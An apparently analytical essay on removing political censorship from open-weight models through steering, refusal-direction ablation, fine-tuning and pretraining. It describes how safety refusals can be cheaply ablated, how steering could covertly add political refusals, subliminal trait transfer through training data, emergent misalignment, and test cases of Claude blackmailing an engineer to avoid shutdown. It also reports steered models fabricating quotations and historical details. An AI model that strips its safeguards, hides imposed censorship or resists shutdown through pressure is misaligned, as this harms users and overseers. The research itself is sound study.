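The steering study did not measure whether the new answers were true. One of its examples asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The original model proposes to talk about "something more positive". The steered model writes a day-by-day account in which soldiers shoot at protesters, so the information was already in the model. But the account lists Chen Ziming among the victims, although he survived, went to prison as an organiser and died in 2014. It also describes soldiers firing into crowds on 1 or 2 June, although the shooting began on the night of 3 June. A reader who had seen only refusals before could not tell which details to trust.

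The same direction can also add refusals. When García-Ferrero and colleagues steered the large model the opposite way, it refused nearly 50% of questions about world politics, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, up from 25%. This had little effect on ordinary prompts. Stronger steering raised the rate to 72% but made the model refuse somewhat more prompts of every kind. When they aimed for 100%, it also refused most ordinary prompts. A host could therefore use steering to make a model refuse political questions, and its customers would see no change in the weights.

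García-Ferrero and colleagues give no costs, but their method allows a rough estimate. Five answers to each of 5,209 prompts make about 26,000 answers, or 52 million tokens if each answer runs to 2,000. A rented server with four data-centre processors would generate these in about five hours for about $80, assuming $4 an hour per processor and 3,000 tokens a second in total. Judging the answers and trying different steering strengths might multiply that cost several times. Two weeks of an engineer's time at $60 an hour would cost $4,800, so labour would again be most of the cost.

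### Steering a political position

A model's political position is more complicated than whether it answers, and the evidence on steering that position is much more mixed.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the direction ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. She then steered the model along it while the model completed 150 phrases. After "Medicare for All would", the model wrote of "a more equitable and effective way to provide healthcare" when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right.

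The steered model also invented quotations. Even with the weakest steering Tam tried, it attributed the "nightmare" line and a made-up estimate of the tax increase to a real Republican congressman. Other completions made up quotations from Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci. Tam built the steering direction from politicians' tweets, so steering along it may make the model write like a partisan source, with names and quotations, as well as take a partisan position.

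Tam calls the changes systematic and predictable, but one of her examples, about adding seats to the Supreme Court, shows the opposite of the intended effect. Democrats had promoted the idea, yet the model pushed left called it a "grave threat" to democracy, while the model pushed right explained that a court of thirteen would be constitutional. Removing the partisan direction altogether didn't make the model neutral either, and it wrote that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the leaning may be spread through the weights or occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild it.

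A realigner who serves several languages would like to compute a direction once and use it in all of them. Gurgurov and colleagues tried this on the same Llama model, with a direction computed from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. They measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 propositions to place the respondent on an economic and a social axis. The direction moved the model's answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but it also made more answers unusable outside English. At a medium strength, a push towards liberal positions in Turkish raised the number of unusable answers from fewer than 1 to about 33 of the 62. A push towards conservative positions in Romanian raised it from 3 to 26. In English the number stayed below 2. When half the answers are missing, the position that the test calculates from the rest doesn't mean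 much.

*Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) reports better results in English, Urdu and Punjabi with two 7-billion-parameter models, one from DeepSeek and one from the French company Mistral. The method cut social bias by 50–60% and economic bias by at most about 30%. It ran on rented graphics processors, which a university group could afford. The main measure is weak, though. It counts words such as "equality" and "diversity" on one side and "heritage" and "stability" on the other, and an answer that contains none of them scores as perfectly neutral. Steering may therefore have changed the models' vocabulary more than the opinions they express. Answers to economic questions in Punjabi also got worse.

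In a follow-up, *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) align the steering directions from different languages before applying them, and steer more strongly when the model is confident of its next word. They report a clear reduction in bias for the DeepSeek model in both widely and less widely used languages, and a smaller, less even reduction for Mistral's model. The method aligns every other language to English, which is convenient but makes the way a model represents politics in English the standard for the other languages.

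Ko's attempt at steering had the most careful design of these and the smallest effect. He computed a direction from answers that took Taipei's side and answers that took Beijing's, and applied it to the ablated Bolt. He wrote eight new pairs of statements to test it before he ran any steered model. Steering raised the model's score by only 0.04 to 0.06 on the scale from −1 to +1. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 0.07 to 0.11, partly because the scores had started high and had more room to fall. Much stronger steering mostly made the model answer yes to both sides. When he asked in Simplified characters whether the Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the PRC, the steered model's written answer still began with yes.

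Ko also tried to close the gap between the two Chinese scripts. He found a direction that clearly separated Traditional from Simplified versions of the statements about Taiwan, but adding it changed the Simplified score by at most 0.03 until the steering was strong enough to spoil the model's answers on every subject. So a direction can separate two kinds of text well without being useful for changing what the model writes.

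### Facts that a model ranks too low

A model may also have learned a fact yet assign a higher probability to a false account. Sanchez (2026) studied this in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, using 31 true statements on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, each paired with false alternatives in the style of the official narrative. A model passes an item if it assigns the true statement a higher probability than every false alternative. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 passed 14 of the 31. It passed eight of the nine neutrally worded statements but only one of the five provocatively worded ones.

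Sanchez attributes the failures to post-training, which he thinks suppresses knowledge that the model still has, but he ran this test on the version of Qwen3 that Alibaba releases without post-training. The text used in pretraining is a more likely cause. The neutral and provocative statements also concern different facts. On Tiananmen, the neutral one is that the government used the army against protesters in 1989, and the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre today. The pretraining text may have contained less about the censorship.

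To correct the ranking, Sanchez trained an adapter of about 786,000 weights, or 0.02% of the size of the smallest model he used. It adjusts the activation after the last layer, just before the model turns it into probabilities for the next word. This goes beyond steering because the adapter learns from examples, but the model's own weights don't change. Training took under a hundred steps, so the computing cost next to nothing. In models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the adapter learned all 15 training facts without making the models worse on ten general facts used as a check. On 16 facts it had not seen, its average pass rate was between 11% and 39%, depending on the model and the adapter's design.

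It isn't clear whether 11–39% is an improvement. In the comparison with the adapters, Sanchez gives the unadapted model's pass rate as 6.5%, but 14 of 31 is 45%, and he doesn't explain the difference. The adapter carries over to new facts if the baseline is 6.5%, but it makes the model worse on everything it wasn't trained on if the baseline is 45%.

The results in ordinary writing are even weaker. A 14-billion-parameter chat model wrote nonsense when the adapter acted on every token of the text, but wrote coherently when it acted only on the token being written. In the second case, Sanchez judged three answers on political subjects to be less censored. The new answer on Tiananmen described protests, whereas the old one had called the details "complex and sensitive", but the passage he quotes doesn't mention killing. The new answer on Xinjiang brought in "counter-terrorism", which is Beijing's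 justification for its policy there.

Sanchez also tried steering, with 30 combinations of layer and strength, and it corrected none of the facts he tested. The test covered only five facts, about matters such as fraud and content moderation, in one 4-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't prove that steering can't correct political falsehoods. The adapter got all five right after he trained it on those same five. His earlier drafts reported that adapters failed on the political facts too, but he later found that a software fault had silently stopped them from learning. The steering result also comes from one person's code, so it deserves some caution, though it agrees with Ko's experiments, in which steering barely changed which of two accounts the model preferred.

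### Ablation

Ablation uses the same kind of direction as steering, but someone edits the weights once instead of pushing the activations each time the model runs. After the edit, the layers can no longer write along that direction or no longer respond to it. Ko credits the underlying discovery to Arditi and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that a single direction carries refusal in chat models. Without that direction, the model answers questions it would have refused.

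A single direction can involve every number in an activation, as v does in the two-number example. García-Ferrero and colleagues found a refusal direction that involves a great many of the activation's numbers. They think this makes the picture more complicated, but it doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

Ablation costs about as much as steering. The work consists of computing the direction, editing the weight files and testing the result. Unlike steering, ablation produces an ordinary set of weights that runs at the usual speed on the usual software, so anyone can publish it and a user needs no special knowledge to run it. Ablated versions have multiplied since hobbyists automated the edit. Low-precision storage can round part of the edit away, which is why the ablated Bolt kept only about half of the intended change in one group of weights.

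Most ablation targets all refusals, including both refusals to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and refusals of dangerous requests. Safety refusals have also proved cheap to remove.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tried a narrower method. He computed a direction for politically sensitive subjects and removed it from four models while they ran, without changing their weights. He reports that this eliminated refusals and that three of the models, one of them from Microsoft, then gave accurate answers. But his figures for those three show only a tiny improvement, which could easily be chance. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, partly accurate answers rose from 5 to 7, and evasions fell from 6 to 4.

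Removing the direction from the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, seriously damaged its factual accuracy. Asked about Tiananmen, the model wrote about Pearl Harbor. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and only 1% were accurate. Some of these answers come from tests at strengths that make the model incoherent, so a careful operator would see fewer errors. Counting only refusals would have made the removal look like a complete success. Frank attributes the errors to the model storing its knowledge of the event and its treatment of the event as sensitive along the same direction, so that removing one also removes the other.

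Frank found that in four of five models, the political direction was almost at right angles to the direction for harmful requests, which suggests that an operator could remove political refusals and keep safety refusals. In the fifth, GLM-4 from the Chinese company Zhipu, the two directions nearly coincided in the early layers with one set of political prompts but not with a broader set. But the small models that García-Ferrero and colleagues steered lost safety refusals, so an operator has to test for this whatever the angle between the two directions.

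Directions do not carry over from one model to another. When Frank applied Qwen's political direction to GLM-4, the model refused 4 of 48 prompts, compared with 5 before. Each new base model therefore needs its own direction. The computing is cheap, but someone has to test the model again each time.

### Which behaviours each method reaches

| Method | Refusal | Reframing | Stance | Facts never learned |
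| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Not tested on a model that still refuses | Plausible, but not tested | Large change in yes-or-no answers | Only what fits in the prompt |
| Steering | Large reduction | Some reduction, of unknown size | Small or erratic change | None |
| Ablation | Nearly complete removal | Some reduction in Qwen, though official terms remain | Moderate change in Qwen, almost none in Bolt | None |

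The entry for steering and reframing is vague because García-Ferrero and colleagues count propaganda and reframing as refusals. Some of the fall in their refusal score from 92.4% to 23.8% must therefore be a fall in reframing, but the score doesn't show how much. Rescoring the steered answers with separate labels for refusal and reframing, like those Yang and colleagues used, would cost a few dollars.

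Frank put 16 questions about Chinese politics to several Qwen models in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four of them. Two Qwen3.5 models, from February 2026, refused none, but an AI judge gave their answers 5 out of 5 for official framing. The exact score is unreliable with so few questions and a single judge, though Yang and colleagues found the same trend in a much larger test. Removing refusals from a model like Qwen3.5 would change almost nothing, because it already answers. To get different answers that persist without a system prompt, someone has to supply examples of better answers.

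## Fine-tuning: how much data it takes and what it changes

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a chosen set of examples. Like ablation, it produces ordinary weights that anyone can publish and run, but it can teach new answers as well as remove refusals. Most of the work is writing and checking the examples.

### Supervised and preference fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a question with a good answer. The software measures how likely the model was to write that answer and adjusts the weights to make it likelier. It tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

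loss = the mean of −ln p over the tokens of the answer

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose the example answer includes the statement that soldiers "fired" on a crowd, and the model assigns "fired" a probability of 0.02. That token adds −ln 0.02 = 3.9 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.60, the token adds only 0.5.

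In preference fine-tuning, each example has a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version:

m = β × [ln(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)]

loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^−m))

The constant β, often 0.1, controls how close the model stays to its starting point. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracketed term is ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39, and m is 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.139. The loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

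In preference training, a model learns only from the difference between the two answers in each pair. In the usual preference data, those two answers are politically similar, so training on it seldom changes a model's values.

Preference training can be powerful when the preferred and rejected answers differ sharply. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) stripped small open models of their safety training and then tried six methods of restoring it, using at most 950 examples. DPO, a preference-training method, generally restored the most safety in Llama 3.1, but it also caused the largest drop in the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. When the researchers repeatedly removed and restored the safety training, the model's abilities declined and each change became harder. It therefore seems wise to start from the developer's own release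 rather than a version others have retrained.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning

In a common set-up, full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to store the weight itself, its latest correction and running averages. R1 has 671 billion weights, so it would need more than ten terabytes, or well over a hundred processors with 80 gigabytes each.

An adapter avoids most of this memory use. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a change to each large table of weights, stored as two thin tables that the software multiplies together. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers, while thin tables of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 hold 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. The base model still has to fit in memory, but the computer keeps the corrections and averages used in training only for the adapter.

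### Building the examples

Perplexity first employed human experts to identify about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*.

Software can find forbidden topics that experts miss. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gets a model to list topics it should avoid, tests each one with several requests, and uses the refused topics to find more. On a model whose safety data is public, the program found 31 of 36 forbidden topics with 1,000 prompts. Asking that model directly for a list worked almost as well, but asking a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 directly did not reveal the censored political topics that the program found. The program detects only refusals, so it misses topics on which a model answers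 with propaganda.

The next step is to collect questions. Perplexity built a classifier to search its users' prompts for censored subjects and kept only those it had permission to use. It collected 40,000 in several languages, as The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports. Real prompts show how people ask about a subject, but a university or ministry is unlikely to have millions of them to search. For its own version of R1, Microsoft used a method open to anyone, which was to collect keywords, turn each into several questions and translate them. Translation matters because the model may keep its old answers in any language missing from the examples.

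The answers are harder to obtain. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges, and it hasn't disclosed where it got them. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it usually skips this step on censored subjects. Rager and colleagues found that the reasoning was missing from 96% of the refusals they examined. When Naseh and colleagues forced the original R1 to begin reasoning, it censored only 2.14% of about 10,000 prompts that it had censored before. Each training example for a model like R1 therefore needs a chain of reasoning as well as an answer.

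Then someone has to check the answers. At five minutes each, 40,000 answers would take one person about 3,300 hours, and 350,000 would take about 29,000 hours, or about 15 working years. A project with 350,000 answers has to leave most of the checking to AI judges, which miss much of the reframing.

### R1 1776 and the return of censorship

Perplexity released R1 1776 on 18 February 2025, about four weeks after DeepSeek released R1 (TestingCatalog, *perplexity ai unlocks r1 1776 for developers with open source release*). Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, according to *R1 1776*, the notes it published with the weights. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. Perplexity reports that the censorship was gone and that the model reasoned as well as R1.

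Those are the company's own measurements, but Naseh and colleagues confirmed part of them. They tested R1 1776 on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and found no censorship in any of the answers. The claim about reasoning is less certain. Microsoft, which was promoting its own version of R1, reports that R1 1776 did significantly worse than R1 on a test of mathematics in Chinese.

At 16 bits per weight, R1 1776 fills about 1,340 gigabytes, so many users will want a quantised copy. Rager and colleagues tested the effect of quantisation on Perplexity's smaller, 70-billion-parameter version. The 16-bit model discussed the sensitive subjects they had found, but the 8-bit model refused ten groups of topics, including some on Taiwan and human rights. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and apologised.

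They saw similar refusals from the model Perplexity offered online. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving a quantised one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's online service and found no censorship, so they probably ran their test after the fix.

An online post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, proposes that fine-tuning had changed the weights by less than the rounding step. Eight-bit storage might round each weight to one of 255 evenly spaced levels. If the largest weight in a block is 0.635, the levels are 0.005 apart. A weight of 0.0412 then rounds to 0.040. If fine-tuning raises that weight to 0.0421, it still rounds to 0.040, so the change is lost.

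But rounding doesn't erase every small change. If fine-tuning raises another weight from 0.0420 to 0.0429, the rounded value jumps from 0.040 to 0.045, more than five times the intended change. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding levels, raising them all by 0.0009 moves 18% of the rounded values up a full step and leaves the rest unchanged. Rounding therefore preserves the average change but adds a lot of noise. That fits another suggestion in the post, that the model had learned a fragile way of not refusing, which small numerical errors could break.

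Rounding can erase the changes completely if the original weights already equal the values being rounded to. The post notes that DeepSeek trained R1 at 8-bit precision, so rounding the full-size R1 1776 back to the same values could restore the censored model almost exactly. This can't explain what happened to the 70-billion-parameter version, which is derived from Meta's Llama. The post doesn't measure how far the weights moved, so its explanation remains a plausible guess.

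### MAI-DS-R1 and what more data bought

Microsoft released its version of R1 on 17 April 2025. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, describe a much larger training set:

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material on censored topics | about 40,000 prompts | about 350,000 examples |
| Additional safety examples | none reported | 110,000, from a public dataset |
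| Source of the questions | users' prompts | keywords turned into questions |
| Source of the answers | undisclosed | R1 and Microsoft's internal models |
| Blocked prompts answered, in Microsoft's test | 99.1% | 99.3% |

*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that one of R1's main fine-tuning stages used about 800,000 examples, so Microsoft's set was more than half that size.

The results for MAI-DS-R1 also come from its developer, Microsoft, which tested the models on 3,300 prompts in eleven languages. The gap between 99.3% and 99.1% is therefore about seven prompts. The original R1 answered about 45% of them. An internal Microsoft model also scored each answer's relevance from 0 to 4, a measure the company calls satisfaction. MAI-DS-R1 scored 2.1 times as high as R1 and 1.3 times as high as R1 1776.

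Hassan and colleagues think R1 1776 scored lower because its answers often follow a template. One of their published examples gives little support for this explanation. Asked for the pros and cons of population control, the original R1 praised the Chinese government's policies, although the question did not mention China. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 both listed pros and cons under similar headings, warned about coercion and criticised China's one-child policy.

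The difference in safety is clearer. On 320 requests for harmful or copyrighted material, MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content less than half as often as either R1 or R1 1776. It is also stricter about copyright and declined to print the lyrics of a Billy Joel song that the other two supplied.

The extra examples barely reduced refusals, because training on Perplexity's 40,000 prompts had already removed nearly all the refusals Microsoft could find. The gain in safety probably came from the 110,000 safety examples. The higher satisfaction score might reflect more data, better training answers, or a judge that favours the style of Microsoft's own models, which wrote some of those answers. Separating these causes would require training the same base model on sets of different sizes with answers of equal quality, and neither company reports doing so. The satisfaction score measures relevance,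 so it doesn't show whether either model's answers are true or balanced.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1 as a case study and calls its censorship a "substantial but partly editable component" of what the model learned. For refusals, "partly" seems to understate how much can be edited, at least at full precision. Neither company published enough to tell whether the same is true of reframing and stance.

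### How synthetic answers pass on values

Having a model write the answers used for fine-tuning is cheaper than paying people to write them, but those answers can pass on the values of the model that wrote them to the model being trained.

Text written by one model can pass on that model's behavior to another, most obviously through its content. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by training Llama, an American model, on text that R1 had written. The training was meant mainly to improve Llama's reasoning, but it also passed on Chinese political refusals. Rager and colleagues found that the original Llama answers questions about Taiwan, human rights and censorship, but the version trained on R1's text refuses. Careful readers could find such refusals in the training text and delete them.

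Values can also pass from one model to another through training data in which a reader wouldn't notice them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue lists of numbers, and then train a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too, and may open an answer with "Purrfect!" *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also pick up traits related to the one its teacher had.

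Paraphrasing, a common way to enlarge a dataset, carries the same risk. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it reword unrelated text without changing the meaning. Training on the result raised a student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. If political leanings spread in the same way, a model trained on a Chinese model's paraphrases of reliable articles about Taiwan might pick up some of the Chinese model's leaning.

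None of these experiments tested political loyalties, though, and the teachers were instructed to love something, which is a stronger influence than an ordinary model's leaning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to adapter training, in which case full fine-tuning might avoid it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the changes such data would make to a student's weights correlate with the direction used to steer the teacher, which offers some hope of detection.

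For now, the safest source of answers for fine-tuning is text written by people, followed by answers from several models that do not share the base model's political leaning. Microsoft used R1 to write some of the answers meant to correct R1. This was cheap, but Microsoft should have tested the retrained model for remaining political leaning as well as for refusals.

### Teaching reasons instead of answers

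The quality of the examples can matter far more than their number. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's efforts to stop its Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained an older Claude on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the test, in which the AI always behaved well. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then had a model write new responses under extra instructions, such as to think openly about its ethical duties, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI in these examples still behaved well, but it usually explained why. The rate fell to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

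Kutasov and colleagues got the same result from 3 million tokens of quite different examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on these examples also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit more than the test-like examples did. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

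For political topics, this suggests that a training answer about the 1989 death toll should explain why the official figure needs attribution and how to weigh other estimates. A model trained on that reasoning might treat another government's figures the same way. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't test political values, and they used only Anthropic's own models and training tools.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on stories and documents about well-behaved AIs helped, and that the benefit lasted through later training. But there is also evidence that such lessons don't spread far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AIs made one of the company's models behave worse in similar situations, but that the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether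 the documents showed good or bad AIs. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A realigner should therefore expect to cover every important subject and language directly.

### Choosing fewer examples

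Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, showed that choosing examples carefully can reduce the data needed. They used a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, each responding to something recognisable, such as financial fraud. They then picked 1,200 harmful requests that covered as many safety-related features as possible for their length. They added 1,200 harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with helpful answers.

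Training on these 2,400 examples took 0.99 processor-hours, compared with 289.2 for a public set of 262,000. Li and colleagues scored each model by combining the share of harmful requests it refused with the share of harmless ones it answered. A Llama model scored 82.3 after training on the small set and 79.4 after training on the large one, and a Qwen model scored 87.1 and 79.7. When trained on a random 2,400 examples from the large set, the models scored only 71.5 and 76.6, so the choice of examples accounts for much of the difference.

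Training the Llama model on 19,000 harmful requests made it refuse slightly more harmful requests than training on the small set did. But it then also refused about half of the harmless ones, because it had been taught to refuse without also being taught to comply. A political dataset could instead weaken safety refusals, which Microsoft guards against by mixing political and safety examples.

Li and colleagues studied safety refusals, so their figures may not hold for political answers, which also have to be factually accurate. Still, a small set that people have read seems a better choice than a large one that only a model has judged, because people can check 2,400 answers in about 200 hours, but nobody will read 350,000.

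AI can also take over some of the experimenting. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented and tested fine-tuning methods against ten faults, such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one data-centre processor. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents optimised for public benchmarks, but a realigner would first have to supply a benchmark for political values. An agent that optimised for Index S alone might well produce a model that recites Taipei's position.

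### When narrow training changes other opinions

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread much further than intended. Rozado showed in 2024 that a modest amount of politically slanted text could shift a model's overall leaning, and researchers have since found that even text without an obvious slant can do so.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics that leaned left or right but were factually defensible. The model's views moved in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Some answers were extreme and far from the training text, such as those endorsing political violence or supposed links between race and intelligence. The effect also appeared in Google's open-weight Gemma 3, and it persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary training data.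 Scores on school mathematics hardly changed, so a test of ability would not have revealed the change in views.

This is the closest evidence we have on political realignment, and it is a serious warning. Someone who trains a model to criticise Beijing's policies might also shift its answers on taxation or policing at home. The tests that Perplexity and Microsoft describe would not detect such a shift, because they cover only censored topics, reasoning and, in Microsoft's case, harmful requests.

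The work follows research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers on other subjects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the effect vanished when the same code was presented as material for a security course, so the apparent purpose of the examples mattered as well as their content. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect has appeared in many kinds of model and with even the smallest adapters, so choosing LoRA over full fine-tuning does not prevent it.

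Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it to a kind of bad character already present in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking the corresponding directions in the activations during training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% of answers to none, and adding them to an untouched model made it misbehave in up to 45.4% of answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that ordinary generalisation from the training data can explain the effect without personas. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict which of its answers will go wrong afterwards.

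*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. Its experiments also produced misalignment, but minor properties of the training data strongly affected the results. A few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that apparent repair came from differences in answer length. A realigner who compares short refusals with long new answers could make the same mistake, so the test should include old and new answers of similar length.

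Testing for a wider political shift costs little, because it only adds some questions to the audit on subjects far from the training set. Graham and colleagues also found a way to check for a shift before fine-tuning. When they placed some of the training examples in a prompt and asked the model about other topics before fine-tuning it, its answers moved in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, though less far. A realigner can run this test in an afternoon, before paying for any training, and rewrite the examples if the model's answers start to favor one side on topics the examples weren't meant to affect.

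## Values learned in pretraining: continued pretraining and new models

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on the subjects its examples cover. Answers on other subjects still depend on what the model learned earlier, mostly in pretraining. If fine-tuning only hides the values learned then, a realigner may have to return to pretraining. The computing can cost from a few hundred dollars to more than $20 million.

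### How deep a value lies

The argument that pretraining goes deep starts from the size of the data, since a model sees vastly more text in pretraining than afterwards. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a trained model to two springs joined end to end. The large pretraining set is a stiff spring and the small alignment set is a soft one, so when new training pulls on the model, the soft spring stretches most:

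size of a dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, a little new training should damage the model's fit to the alignment set roughly 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity. Their proof treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, but in practice models are trained on them in sequence, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

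In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers was easier, as measured by loss, in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721).

In another experiment, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models given the largest number of safe or positive examples lost that behaviour fastest, then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models pretrained on more text.

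This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the second round of training taught the opposite behaviour and the models may have just learned what they were shown. The tasks were also not political. If elasticity is real, a realigner can easily remove the developer's refusals, but somebody else who fine-tunes the model again can also easily remove the realigner's corrections.

Experiments suggest that further training can quickly change the political opinions a model learned in pretraining, though steering them in a chosen direction seems harder. In *Value Drifts*, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on real conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first 9% of training. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained a model to prefer either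 coastal or Southern American sports teams, expecting the first version to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved far from the original model's, usually in similar directions and with no clear liberal or conservative lean.

Earlier training can still affect how a model responds to interventions after later training has changed its answers. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that all ended up favouring Republican answers. Steering flipped 16% of the answers in models that were neutral after their first round of training, but only 6% in models that already leaned Republican at that point. An intervention that changed the weights flipped 36% and 20% respectively. The models that had leaned Republican for longer may also have leaned more strongly, which would explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues created the early leanings by fine-tuning,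 so the result is evidence about the order of training in general, not about pretraining in particular.

### Putting values into the pretraining text

A direct test of whether text about badly behaved AIs makes a model behave badly requires training models that differ only in their pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on 4,174 dilemmas, each with one good and one bad option, such as whether to make a model's successor loyal to the developers or to the model itself.

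The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered the rate to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%. The documents covered the situations in these questions, but the rate also fell on questions they did not cover, from 40% to 6%.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with more than two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents, so the pretraining text still mattered. But another model, trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs, also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training, which would be unexpected if values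 learned in pretraining simply persisted.

The most useful result for a realigner is that the documents worked almost as well when added late in training. Tice and colleagues took the finished ordinary model and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from the new documents and half from old training text. After post-training, it chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on ten times as many such documents throughout. A full training run took about 20,000 processor-hours on H100s. Training on one billion tokens takes 1/550 of that, or about 36 hours, which costs about $145 at $4 an hour. Writing 500 million tokens of documents with a model would cost more, about $500 at an assumed $1 per million tokens. The extra training also lowered average scores on tests of ability by about two points.

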